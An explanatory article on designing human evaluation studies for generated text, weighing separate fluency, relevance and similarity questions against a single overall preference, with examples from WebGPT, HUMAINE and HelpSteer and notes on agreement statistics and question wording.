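# Asking annotators about fluency, relevance and similarity before their overall preference

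## What the annotator is asked, and the terms needed to follow it

Developers of text-generating systems can compare how well the systems write by running a human evaluation study, in which people called annotators read machine-generated texts and answer questions about them. In an overview of the field, van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, call this the gold standard, though a slow and expensive one. Researchers in many such studies ask several aspect questions, each about one named quality of a text, such as its fluency. They also ask for the annotator's overall preference, meaning which text is better, all things considered.

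### An invented item

The item below is invented, and so is the annotator who answers it.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain in two sentences why bread dough has to rest before baking. |
| Reference (written by a person) | Resting gives the yeast time to produce gas, which makes the dough rise. It also relaxes the gluten, so the loaf is easier to shape. |
| Output A | Yeast produces the gas that makes dough rise, and bakers have relied on it for thousands of years. Most of them now buy it dried, in small packets. |
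| Output B | The dough must to rest because the gluten need time for relax, and after it is more easy to shape. Without rest the loaf come out dense and tough. |

| Question, in the order shown | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which output is more fluent? | A |
| Which output is more relevant to the prompt? | B |
| Which output is closer in meaning to the reference? | Tie |
| Which output do you prefer overall? | B |

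Fluency is how grammatical and natural the language is, regardless of content. A easily wins on fluency. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) explicitly told annotators to ignore accuracy and relevance when comparing fluency. Relevance is how well a text addresses the prompt or continues the given context. A does badly on relevance because it digresses to dried yeast and never mentions resting. Similarity is how close a text is to a stated source or reference, in meaning or in style. A and B tie on similarity because the reference makes two points and each text includes one of them, A the point about gas and B the point about gluten.

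The first three answers do not determine the fourth. This annotator cared more about getting an answer than about grammar, but somebody else could give the same three aspect answers and then choose A. A pair like this one, where each text is better on a different aspect, is called a conflict pair. The answers also may not be independent, either because a general impression of a text affects the judgements of its separate qualities (the halo effect) or because earlier questions change the answer to a later one (the priming effect).

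The similarity question needs care because the reference is only one of many good answers. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) survey the evidence on automatic scores that reward resemblance to a reference, and conclude that resemblance is a poor measure of quality and becomes a worse one as tasks get more open-ended. A human annotator can recognize the same point in different words, but will still judge a good explanation less similar if it makes different points from the reference.

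### The closest published protocols

No published protocol appears to use exactly these four questions. The nearest is probably the one used to compare search suggestions in *Entity-Centric Query Refinement* (Wadden, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). Given a query such as "Action films", two systems each proposed a set of narrower queries. Annotators first checked every narrower query for fluency and relevance, yes or no, and stopped if fewer than half of either set passed. Otherwise they compared the two sets on comprehensiveness, interestingness and non-redundancy, and then on usefulness, choosing A, B or equally good each time. The last question began "Overall, how useful are the refinements". The order is much like that of the invented item, but annotators judged the fluency and relevance of each suggestion separately instead of comparing A and B on them, and they had no reference text.

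*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) asked annotators to rank machine-written answers by which one "sounds better fluent and reasonable" for the instruction and which one "aligns better with the reference sentence". The instructions added that the reference was just one possible answer. Annotators dragged the answers into a single order, so readers can't tell whether fluency or the reference decided the ranking.

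Other recent protocols keep the answers separate, but none covers fluency, relevance, similarity and overall preference together. For *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), an evaluator scored two responses to each of 60 prompts from 1 to 5 on relevance and on fluency, with no reference and no overall question. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), judges chose the better-written of two excerpts and, in a separate judgement of style, chose the excerpt closer to an original text. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), the first question is which answer looks more like the work of a real user, and the second is "Which answer would you prefer to like or endorse?" Both appear on the same page, with an instruction to treat them as separate judgements.

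Similarity can take two questions, one about style and one about meaning. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), annotators saw a sample of a target author's writing and chose which of two rewrites better matched its style, or answered "tie" or "neither". They then saw the text that both rewrites were based on and judged how well each kept its meaning. A rewrite can match the style but lose the meaning, or the reverse, so answers to a single question about which text is "closer" would be hard to interpret.

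### Comparisons and ratings

The invented annotator made pairwise comparisons, each time choosing between two texts or declaring a tie. The main alternative is a rating, a score given to one text on a fixed scale. Van Miltenburg and Lin describe five-point scales as common. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) used a fluency scale for translations into English that ran from 1, "Incomprehensible", to 5, "Flawless English".

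Ratings can be converted into comparisons by subtracting one score from the other. Annotators for HelpSteer2, a dataset of model responses, rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts a one-point gap between two responses as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. Comparisons can't be converted back into ratings, because the preferred response may still be bad. Converting ratings also misses some preferences, since two texts rated 4 count as a tie even if the annotator would have preferred one when seeing them side by side.

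A comparison can also record how strongly the annotator prefers one answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants rated which answer they would rather receive on a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

### Who answers

A crowd worker is hired for short tasks through a platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific and doesn't need expertise. An expert annotator is chosen for a relevant skill, though studies differ in what they count as relevant. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that experts in MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of model responses, are people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. The experts in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* were 28 writers from graduate writing programmes, all of whom had taught undergraduate writing.

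Many annotators are neither experts nor crowd workers. *Too Good to Be Real?* used 100 university students. *ParaGuide* (2023), which concerns rewriting emails in a more or less formal style, used native English speakers from the researchers' own department, because the researchers worried that crowd workers would use a language model to do the task. Since experts and crowd workers do not always judge alike, the finding that "human annotators preferred A" is hard to interpret without knowing who the annotators were.

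### What the answers are for

Researchers use the answers to rank systems and to train reward models.

The simplest ranking counts how often each system wins. A more careful one, which *FACE* (2023) adopts for human preferences, is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system *i* a score β_i, and the chance that system *i* beats system *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

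Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The analyst picks the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. This puts the systems on one scale even if some were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them.

A reward model is trained on human preferences to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train a language model. Reward models are commonly trained with the same formula, but with a score for each individual output, which a neural network computes from the prompt and the text. The trained network can score texts that no annotator has read, and the language model learns to produce text that scores well.

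The choice of answers used in that training matters because it can change which response counts as preferred. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons. For each one, two crowd workers and two experts judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses only the overall answers in its experiments and drops the ties. For *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, annotators instead assessed each response for relevance and fluency, and the researchers converted those assessments into pairwise preferences. In the invented item, B wins if the annotator is asked directly, but counting one point for fluency and one for relevance gives a draw.

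### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same answer. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who answered at random would still agree quite often. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, with no ties allowed, and agree on 70. Each of them chooses A half the time. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would choose A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both would choose B on another 0.25, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.50. The statistic known as Cohen's kappa subtracts this from the observed agreement and divides by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

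kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Callison-Burch and colleagues follow the common convention of calling values from 0.21 to 0.4 "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.6 "moderate". On this scale, 70% agreement is only at the top of "fair".

The chance level depends on the number of options. Callison-Burch and colleagues set it at one in five for a five-point scale and one in three for a comparison with ties. Their annotators gave identical fluency scores 40% of the time, so kappa was (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25.

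Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on almost every item, if nearly all their answers are the same. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 sentences for fluency, and each marks a different one as not fluent. They agree on 98 sentences, but chance agreement is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, so kappa is slightly below zero. In a milder case, Wadden and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.37 for fluency and 0.61 for relevance. They called the fluency figure "deceptively low" because more than 99% of the suggestions had passed the fluency check.

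Other statistics correct for chance differently, so the choice of statistic can change how strong the agreement appears. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), annotators chose which of two rewrites sounded more like the original writer, and one system won at a similar rate on nearly every item. Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows any number of annotators and missing answers, was 0.103. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided answers, was 0.303 on the same data. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which statistic was used and roughly how the answers were distributed.

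People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 51 (68%). When the original preference was slight, they did so in only 17 of 29. If people reverse or drop about a third of their own preferences, we can't realistically expect two different people to agree perfectly.

### From adequacy and fluency to preference

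Asking annotators separate questions goes back to machine translation. In 1992 ARPA, a US defence research agency, had panels of professional translators grade machine output as if a human translator had written it. According to White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, the panels were dropped because it was very hard to get enough translators for a week or more, and even harder to get them to agree. They were replaced by two judgements, adequacy and fluency, that literate people with no foreign language could make. For adequacy, evaluators took a professional translation fragment by fragment and judged how much of its information they could find in the machine's version. For fluency, the same people judged whether each sentence read like good English, without reference to the professional translation. The question about closeness to a reference developed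 from adequacy. By 2007, scoring fluency and adequacy on five-point scales had become the most widely used method, but Callison-Burch and colleagues found that kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, was only 0.250 for fluency and 0.226 for adequacy. It was 0.373 when annotators ranked whole sentences from best to worst, and they suggested replacing the scales with ranking. Later work has often used both scales and comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries, and in a separate task rated them on seven-point scales for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) also kept the old order of questions, with annotators judging fluency before they saw the reference and adequacy afterwards. In MultiPref, the same annotator answers aspect questions and gives an overall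 preference about the same pair, which makes it possible to study how the two relate. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) does this by trying to predict an annotator's overall preference, once from that person's own three aspect answers and once from the average of the other three annotators' answers.

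## Deciding whether to ask several questions or only one

The annotator in the bread example preferred output B. If the overall preference had been the only question, B's developer would have learned that B won but nothing about its grammar. Whether the extra questions are worth asking depends on what the developer would do with the answers and how much longer the annotator would take to give them.

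### What the extra questions add and cost

Aspect questions can make annotators check things they would otherwise skip. A person comparing two fluent answers may not consider whether the facts are right, and overall scores tend to give factual errors little weight. An annotator who is asked about accuracy has to at least think about it.

The answers to separate questions also help explain a result. Two systems that each win half of their comparisons look identical in a single-question study, even if one writes better sentences and the other sticks closer to the prompt, and their developers would therefore want to fix different things.

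Developers can also train on the aspects separately. A reward model trained on several ratings can give each text several scores, rather than the single score it would give if trained only on overall preferences. A developer can then filter out long-winded responses, for example, without hiring anyone to read them again. The developer has to decide how much each score counts, but can calculate weights from the aspect answers themselves.

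Some questions take much longer to answer than others. Once annotators have read both bread answers, they can judge fluency in seconds, but to judge whether each claim has support, they have to open and read sources. Long lists of questions also tire annotators, who may start giving every aspect the same answer, and sometimes nobody uses the answers to the extra questions.

### WebGPT: seven steps, one answer used

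That happened in a large project in 2021. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. They needed people to compare pairs of answers, and they wanted the comparisons to be as unambiguous as possible. Their procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
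2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references it relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported it is and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and coherence.
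7. Weigh everything up and compare the answers on overall usefulness.

Each comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the project's around 21,500 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. Most of the 56 contractors who provided the data had at least an undergraduate degree. They earned an hourly wage, so working slowly didn't reduce their pay.

Researchers and contractors agreed on 74% of a shared set of about 100 comparisons, and contractors agreed with each other on 73%. If one person chose a winner and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement. If people picked A and B equally often and rarely declared a tie, chance would give about 50%, so 74% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, which is "moderate" on the usual scale. The annotators were educated people who spent ten minutes working carefully on each comparison.

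The ten-minute average covers both long and short versions of the task, so it does not show how long all seven steps take. For most of the project, Nakano and colleagues required the full procedure in only 10% of tasks and made everything except the final rating optional in the other 90%. Towards the end, they made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory in every task. Contractors who skipped every optional step still had to read two answers and their references.

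The researchers trained the reward model only on the final rating. They merged "much better" with "better", so the training labels did not show how strong a preference was. They also tried training the model to predict some of the annotators' other answers along with the final rating, hoping it would learn more about what makes a response good, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

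This is decent evidence that a reward model can do without the aspect answers, though weaker than it looks. Most comparisons came from the period when those answers were optional, so the model may have had few of them to learn from. The final rating may also have reflected most of the information in those answers, since contractors gave it after the other steps and had instructions to prioritize unsupported information, then whether the answer dealt with the core question.

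The experiment also doesn't show whether the extra steps improved the final rating. A contractor who has just marked four claims as unsupported will probably give a better-informed rating than one who has skimmed the answer, even if nobody looks at the marks. The 74% agreement figure isn't broken down by full and shortened comparisons, so it can't be used to test this.

Nakano and colleagues used a much shorter form for one evaluation, which compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers care about, so they hired new contractors who had not seen the long instructions and asked them which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which was more useful overall. WebGPT won 69% of these comparisons. The researchers still trusted the comparisons made under the long instructions more,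 partly because minimal instructions make it harder to know which criteria people are applying. In those comparisons, WebGPT beat human-written answers 56% of the time. The two percentages can't be used to judge which procedure works better, because the competing answers were different.

Fatigue is harder to assess. In surveys, the vast majority of contractors said they enjoyed the work, and a significant minority found it repetitive. But the surveys went only to people who had completed at least 32 tasks, which leaves out anyone who gave up early, and one of the three surveys was about a different task.

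### HUMAINE: four aspects and an overall winner

The main purpose of HUMAINE, a much larger study, was to collect the aspect answers. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 language models. All three work at Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants, so they have some interest in showing that this kind of study is worth paying for.

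Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once, with every message going to both. After at least three exchanges they said which model was better, or declared a tie, on four aspects:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety

Annotators also chose an overall winner. The median session lasted about 15 minutes, including the conversation. Annotators presumably spent most of that time chatting and reading, so the four aspect questions took little time compared with WebGPT's claim-by-claim checks.

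The aspects came from a pilot in which 514 people rated conversations on 30 scales, from tone to cultural awareness. The ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers could not separate many of the qualities. In a statistical model with five underlying qualities, the estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning and understanding" was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the two were in effect the same quality in the model. The researchers settled on four groups.

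The pilot is a good argument against long questionnaires, since most of the 30 ratings repeated information from the others. The overlap doesn't show that the qualities themselves are inseparable, because a halo effect or people rushing through 30 scales would produce the same pattern.

Even with only four aspects, the models' rankings varied from one aspect to another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Grok 3 ranked 2nd on task performance but 8th on both communication style and fluidity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked 2nd on fluidity, 7th on task performance and 12th on trust and safety. Companies choosing a model for medical questions and for small talk could reasonably weigh these rankings differently, and the overall ranking alone would not show why.

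The paper ranks Gemini first on every dimension in one passage but ranks a DeepSeek model first on communication style in another. The large shifts for Grok and Magistral don't depend on which passage is right.

### What a 65% tie rate means

Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. At those rates, 1,000 comparisons would yield about 350 winners on trust, ethics and safety and about 900 overall. The tie rate for task performance rose from 32% among people aged 18 to 34 to 39% among those aged 55 and over, while the rate for communication style was between 17% and 20% in every age group.

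Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65%. The models may have become about equally safe, or safety may be hard to judge from this kind of conversation.

If the models really are equally safe, the ties are correct, and any ranking on safety comes from chance or from people's general liking for one model. Magistral ranked 2nd on fluidity but 12th on safety, which is some evidence against general liking, since that should have raised its safety rank towards its fluidity rank. Chance could still explain the drop, because nearly two-thirds of the safety comparisons had no winner.

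The conversations support the idea that safety was hard to judge. Participants picked their own topics, and about 72% of the conversations were requests for information. Sport and cooking together made up about 16%. When two models explain something like the offside rule, participants will rarely have a reason to call one more ethical. The researchers lean towards this explanation in their discussion, and recommend scenarios designed to bring out the relevant behaviour. However, health was the most common topic, at about 13%, and one would expect reliability to matter in those conversations and sometimes to differ between models.

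People's judgements of harm also seem unreliable in general. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often answer without a real preference, especially when a question involves values. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This makes it more plausible that many HUMAINE participants had no firm view on safety, although the finding comes from different people answering different questions.

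Difficulty of judgement looks like the better explanation, but a tie could mean either "these are equal" or "I can't tell". A follow-up study could offer both answers and include some pairs in which one response has a deliberate safety fault. Ties on those pairs would show that annotators were missing differences. If annotators caught the faults but still tied the ordinary pairs, the models probably do behave alike in everyday conversation.

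The question took annotators' time but produced ties in about two-thirds of cases, so researchers should hesitate before adding it to another study of open-ended chat. It might separate the models much more often with prompts chosen to test safety.

The tie rate for the overall winner was low, and people could usually name a favourite even when they saw no difference on a particular aspect. They may have been adding up small differences, or responding to something that none of the four aspects covered. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that creativity, humour or empathy might matter in some conversations.

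### HelpSteer: attribute ratings against preferences

Nvidia has collected both kinds of answer for training reward models. In its HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, then released preferences that the same annotators had given after the ratings. Annotators could choose one of six levels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or reject both responses.

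The researchers wanted preferences mainly because annotators can prefer one of two responses even when they rate both equally. This happened in their data, where annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Preferences that the researchers calculated from the ratings also worked poorly for training in early experiments.

Annotators had no tie option, which was meant to stop them from avoiding a choice. The guidelines told those who considered two responses tied to prefer the shorter one, so some of the slight preferences in the dataset result from an instruction about length. Some annotators chose a winner as required and then wrote that the responses were equal. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about answers like these because a reward model cannot distinguish them from real preferences.

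Wang and colleagues had both kinds of data on the same responses, so they could compare reward models trained on each. They scored the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of prompts where the model favours the better response, averaged over four categories.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
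| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, with stronger ones counting for more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences | 93.7 |
| Preferences with written explanations | 88.1 |
| Preferences alone, in the same format as the row above | 90.0 |

The four extra attributes showed no benefit, even though the five-attribute model had an advantage: the researchers chose the weights for its five scores that did best on RewardBench itself. The gap of 0.6 points is too small to prove that the attributes did harm. Combining helpfulness ratings with preferences did help a little, which suggests that rating a text and comparing it with another capture slightly different things.

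These results are from 2024, and the benchmark, RewardBench, has since become less useful. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dropped it because the top models were scoring above 95% and because accidental features, such as the formatting of a maths answer, could reveal which response was better. Differences of under a point on RewardBench are therefore a poor basis for choosing an annotation format.

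Nvidia's 2025 dataset contains more than 40,000 pairs of responses, with preferences and short justifications but not the attribute ratings. Nvidia still asked about separate aspects, according to the annotators' guidelines. Before ranking a pair, annotators rated each response on five scales, ticked boxes for specific faults such as repetition or missing information, and wrote 50 to 250 words on its helpfulness. Their preferences were supposed to follow from the ratings, with "much better" reserved for a helpfulness gap of two points or more.

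HelpSteer3-Preference and WebGPT both show that preferences alone can train a good reward model, but neither shows that annotators would have given equally good preferences if they had been asked nothing else. A study could test this by randomly assigning annotators to answer either the full set of questions or only the preference question.

The guidelines suggest that some of the questions were unnecessary. Annotators were normally not supposed to let verbosity or complexity directly affect their preference, and could use them only to break a tie on everything else. Rating these two qualities therefore did very little to help annotators decide which response they preferred, though researchers might still want to know how long-winded a response is.

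### Asking for an explanation instead

Another option is to ask annotators which text is better and then ask why. They can mention problems that nobody thought to put in the questionnaire, and they don't have to form an opinion on every aspect.

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference explained each comparison in about 100 words, in their own way and with few instructions, so Wang and colleagues had to clean up the explanations. They discarded about 8% because the annotator never said which response was better. In the rest, they had to find the sentence that stated the preference and separate it from the reasons.

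Finding out which attributes mattered was even harder. The researchers first searched the explanations for words that indicated a given attribute, then asked a language model whether each explanation discussed it.

| Attribute | Explanations containing a matching keyword | Explanations discussing it, according to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
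| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

Both methods put helpfulness and correctness well ahead of the rest, but their figures differ so much that neither column is a good substitute for asking annotators about each attribute. An annotator who doesn't mention coherence may have found the two responses equally coherent, or may never have thought about it. These annotators had also just rated the same five attributes, which probably made them think of those words. Annotators who hadn't been asked about individual attributes might have given quite different reasons.

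The explanations did not improve training either. A model trained to write an explanation with its verdict scored 88.1, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that more structured explanations might work better.

Later results suggest that the weakness came from imitating people's explanations, and that reasoning in words can help a reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used reinforcement learning to train models that write their own critique before giving a score. The best of these reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, against 82.4% for the best conventional reward model. However, the critique-writing models started from a different base model and needed more than a hundred times as much computation per judgement.

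In a study of a few hundred comparisons, explanations are probably most useful in the pilot. A researcher can read 50 of them in an afternoon, see which qualities people keep mentioning, and turn those into aspect questions. In a study of 20,000 comparisons, a person or a program has to code all the explanations, and the results will depend on how they are coded. The 2025 guidelines cut the explanation of a preference to one or two sentences, which makes it quicker to write and easier to check.

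### When one question is enough

One question is enough if the study only needs to show which system people prefer and nobody plans to act on the reasons. HUMAINE's overall question separated the models far more often than its question about safety did. One question is also enough for training a reward model that gives a single score, since neither WebGPT nor HelpSteer2 found a clear gain from adding answers about individual aspects.

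A single question also works only if annotators notice what matters without being prompted. They can be expected to do so when comparing two versions of a birthday message, but may not with two medical answers, because a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one and people may not check unless the task requires it. Instructions can help by listing what to consider and in what order, as WebGPT's did for the final rating. If a pilot shows that the aspects nearly always favour the same text as the overall preference, asking about them separately adds little. But if the aspects favour different texts in many pairs, a single answer will hide the trade-offs people are making.

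Budget matters too, because annotators could spend the time taken by extra questions on more comparisons. Suppose an annotator needs two minutes to read two texts and give an overall preference, plus one minute to answer the aspect questions, and the budget covers 100 hours. The margins of error below are for a win rate near 50%, assuming independent comparisons and no ties.

| Design | Comparisons | Margin for the overall win rate | Margin for each aspect |
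|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference only | 3,000 | ±1.8 points | – |
| Aspect questions every time | 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±2.2 points |
| Aspect questions in a random 10% | 2,857 | ±1.8 points | ±5.8 points |

In this example, asking every question every time reduces the precision of the main result by only 0.4 points, which is worthwhile for anyone who will use the aspect answers. But if each aspect question required ten minutes of fact-checking, the same budget would cover only a few hundred full comparisons. The 10% design, which resembles what WebGPT did for most of its project, hardly reduces precision at all. Its aspect results are rough, but they would be enough to show that a system winning 55% of comparisons overall was losing two-thirds of them on fluency.

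## Choosing and wording the quality questions

Researchers who ask about separate qualities have to define each one, because two studies can both report results for "fluency" after asking annotators quite different things.

### One name for several qualities

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 165 papers with a human evaluation from two decades of the main conferences on natural language generation. They found 478 evaluations, each of a single quality, and 204 different names for these qualities. When they grouped the evaluations by what each seemed to measure, 71 distinct qualities remained. Some names, such as "readability", had different meanings in different papers. Papers also use different names for the same quality. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) gives the example of two papers that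 both measured grammatical correctness, one calling it "fluent" and the other "readability".

Readers often can't find out what the name of a quality meant. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 were reported without a definition and 311 without the question that annotators saw. Even specialists disagreed about what was being measured. When nine of the researchers separately labelled the qualities in ten other papers, their alpha (agreement corrected for chance) was only 0.12. They revised their instructions afterwards, but the count of 71 distinct qualities is still rough.

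The number of names has kept growing. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), which covers 2020 to 2025, collected 7,418 differently worded criteria and used a language model to match them to a standard list of 111 qualities. Only six qualities had to be added to the list. Many of the 7,418 are presumably small variations in wording, so the figure can't be compared with the earlier 204.

Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, offer a practical remedy, a form called the Human Evaluation Datasheet. For each quality, researchers record:

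- the name that annotators saw, and its equivalent in a standard list
- the definition and the question, word for word
- the number of possible answers, what they were and how they appeared on screen
- how the researchers turned the answers into scores and tested the differences
- how far annotators agreed with each other and with themselves

Belz and Thomson recommend filling in the form before the study starts. To find the standard equivalent of a quality, researchers should look first at the question annotators are asked and last at the quality's name.

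They also classify each quality by whether it concerns a text's form, its content or both, and by whether annotators can judge it from the text alone or only against something else, such as the prompt. These distinctions help with wording the questions. Fluency concerns form, and annotators can judge it from the text alone. Relevance is mostly about content, and annotators need the prompt to judge it.

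The wordings below are invented, and the rest of this section gives the reasons for them.

| Quality | Poor wording | Better wording | What to show | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Which text is better written? | Which text reads more like the work of a careful native speaker? | Both texts | Truth, relevance, completeness, length |
| Relevance | Which text is more relevant? | Which text does more to answer the question above? | The whole prompt and any earlier conversation | Grammar, style, truth |
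| Similarity in meaning | Which text is more similar? | Which text keeps more of the original's meaning, without adding to it? | The original, clearly labelled | Wording, grammar, whether the original is true |
| Similarity in style | Which text is closer to the author? | Which text sounds more like the person who wrote these samples? | Several samples, preferably on other subjects | Subject matter, truth |

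### Fluency

Annotators can interpret "fluent" in many ways. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) gives five definitions of a narrower quality, grammaticality. The shortest is just "whether the target text is grammatical". A longer one adds "regardless of its content and meaning" and lists errors to look for, such as wrong tenses and prepositions. Without that phrase, annotators may penalize a false or silly sentence even if its grammar is perfect.

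Grammar is only part of fluency. "The dough has need of a rest by reason of its yeast" breaks no obvious rule, but hardly anyone would write it. The Norwegian guidelines in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* deal with this by listing unnatural phrasing and phrases translated too literally from English, alongside errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation. They also settle cases that would otherwise divide annotators:

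- A response partly in another language is less fluent than one in Norwegian.
- Technical terms are fluent if the writer uses them correctly.
- Formatting doesn't count unless it makes the text harder to read.
- In a response containing computer code, only the ordinary prose counts.

Five native speakers compared 300 pairs of responses under these guidelines. Excluding ties, their individual choices matched the group's consensus 83.2% of the time. Each annotator spent 15 to 20 hours on the task, or three to four minutes per pair, mostly because the researchers had picked prompts likely to produce long responses.

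*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 language varieties, from Australian English to romanized Urdu, so it defines fluency in a way that applies to any language without a separate list of errors for each. The standard is the proficiency of "an expert-level native speaker". The question for annotators was whether a response was "coherent, well-versed, clear, and free from grammatical errors". Native speakers from the relevant region scored each response from 1 to 5, using a written description of every score. A response scoring 3 has no major grammatical errors but plain sentences, while one scoring 5 has varied sentences and no wasted words.

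The MENLO scale covers a broader quality than the Norwegian one. If a response is natural and grammatical but twice as long as it needs to be, the MENLO annotators should mark it down, because their scale includes conciseness, while the Norwegian annotators should ignore its length. The MENLO scale also rewards effective use of bullet points. The narrower Norwegian definition is safer in a study that also asks about relevance, because padding could otherwise lower a text's scores on both questions.

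Whitehouse and colleagues ran a pilot in five languages, then made the guidelines more concrete. The share of paired fluency ratings within one point of each other rose from 76% in the pilot to 82% in the final dataset. Better wording may have helped, but the researchers also changed the prompts, built a new annotation tool and added 42 language varieties. This is also a loose measure of agreement, because two people picking scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

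They also report an alpha of 0.82 for fluency, which would be very high but is hard to reconcile with the 18% figure. If 18% of paired ratings were at least two points apart, an alpha based on squared differences could be at most about 0.71, given how much the ratings varied. Agreement was probably good, though perhaps not as good as an alpha of 0.82 would indicate.

### Relevance

A relevance question should be about the text that annotators are judging. But in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues defined answer relevancy for participants as "how relevant (or similar) the context provided was to the user query". The context was a passage given to the language models along with the question. Read literally, the definition is about that passage, not the answer, and "or similar" adds another quality.

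Their participants had trouble deciding whether to judge how closely an answer reproduced the passage or how well it answered the question. One called this the "triangle of comparison". Participants also found it hard to separate relevance from "context adherence", and readability from fluency. They described such criteria as circular and redundant. They had supervisors in the room to answer questions, but most crowd workers would not have that help.

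A question about relevance can avoid the word "relevant" by asking "Which text does more to answer the question?" For a story, the equivalent might be "Which continuation fits better with the story so far?" Either way, annotators need to see everything the system was given. An answer about yeast can look like a digression if they can't see an earlier message asking about yeast.

Researchers should settle some cases in advance:

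- "Dough rests so that the salt can evaporate" is false, but it is a relevant answer to the question about bread. If annotators mark it down for being false, the relevance score becomes partly an accuracy score.
- A refusal such as "I can't help with that" responds to the prompt without answering it, so it should normally lose.
- The bread prompt asked for two sentences. Annotators need to know whether a five-sentence answer loses marks for relevance or for nothing at all.

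### Similarity

Annotators can't answer "Which text is more similar?" until they know which text to compare with and what kind of similarity to judge.

| Text | How it resembles the original |
|---|---|
| The production of gas by yeast is a gradual process, for which a period of rest is required. | Meaning |
| Let the dough rest. The yeast needs time to make salt. | Wording and style |
| Heat the oven first. The loaf needs a hot start. | Style |

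An annotator could reasonably call either of the first two texts the most similar, so high disagreement might only mean that annotators were judging different kinds of similarity.

The comparison text matters just as much. In a rewriting task, it could be the original text, a person's rewrite of it, or samples of the target author's other work. A good rewrite in a new style should be close to the original in meaning but not in style. Samples on other subjects are useful for judging style because they stop annotators from matching topics. One short sample may not show what is typical of the author.

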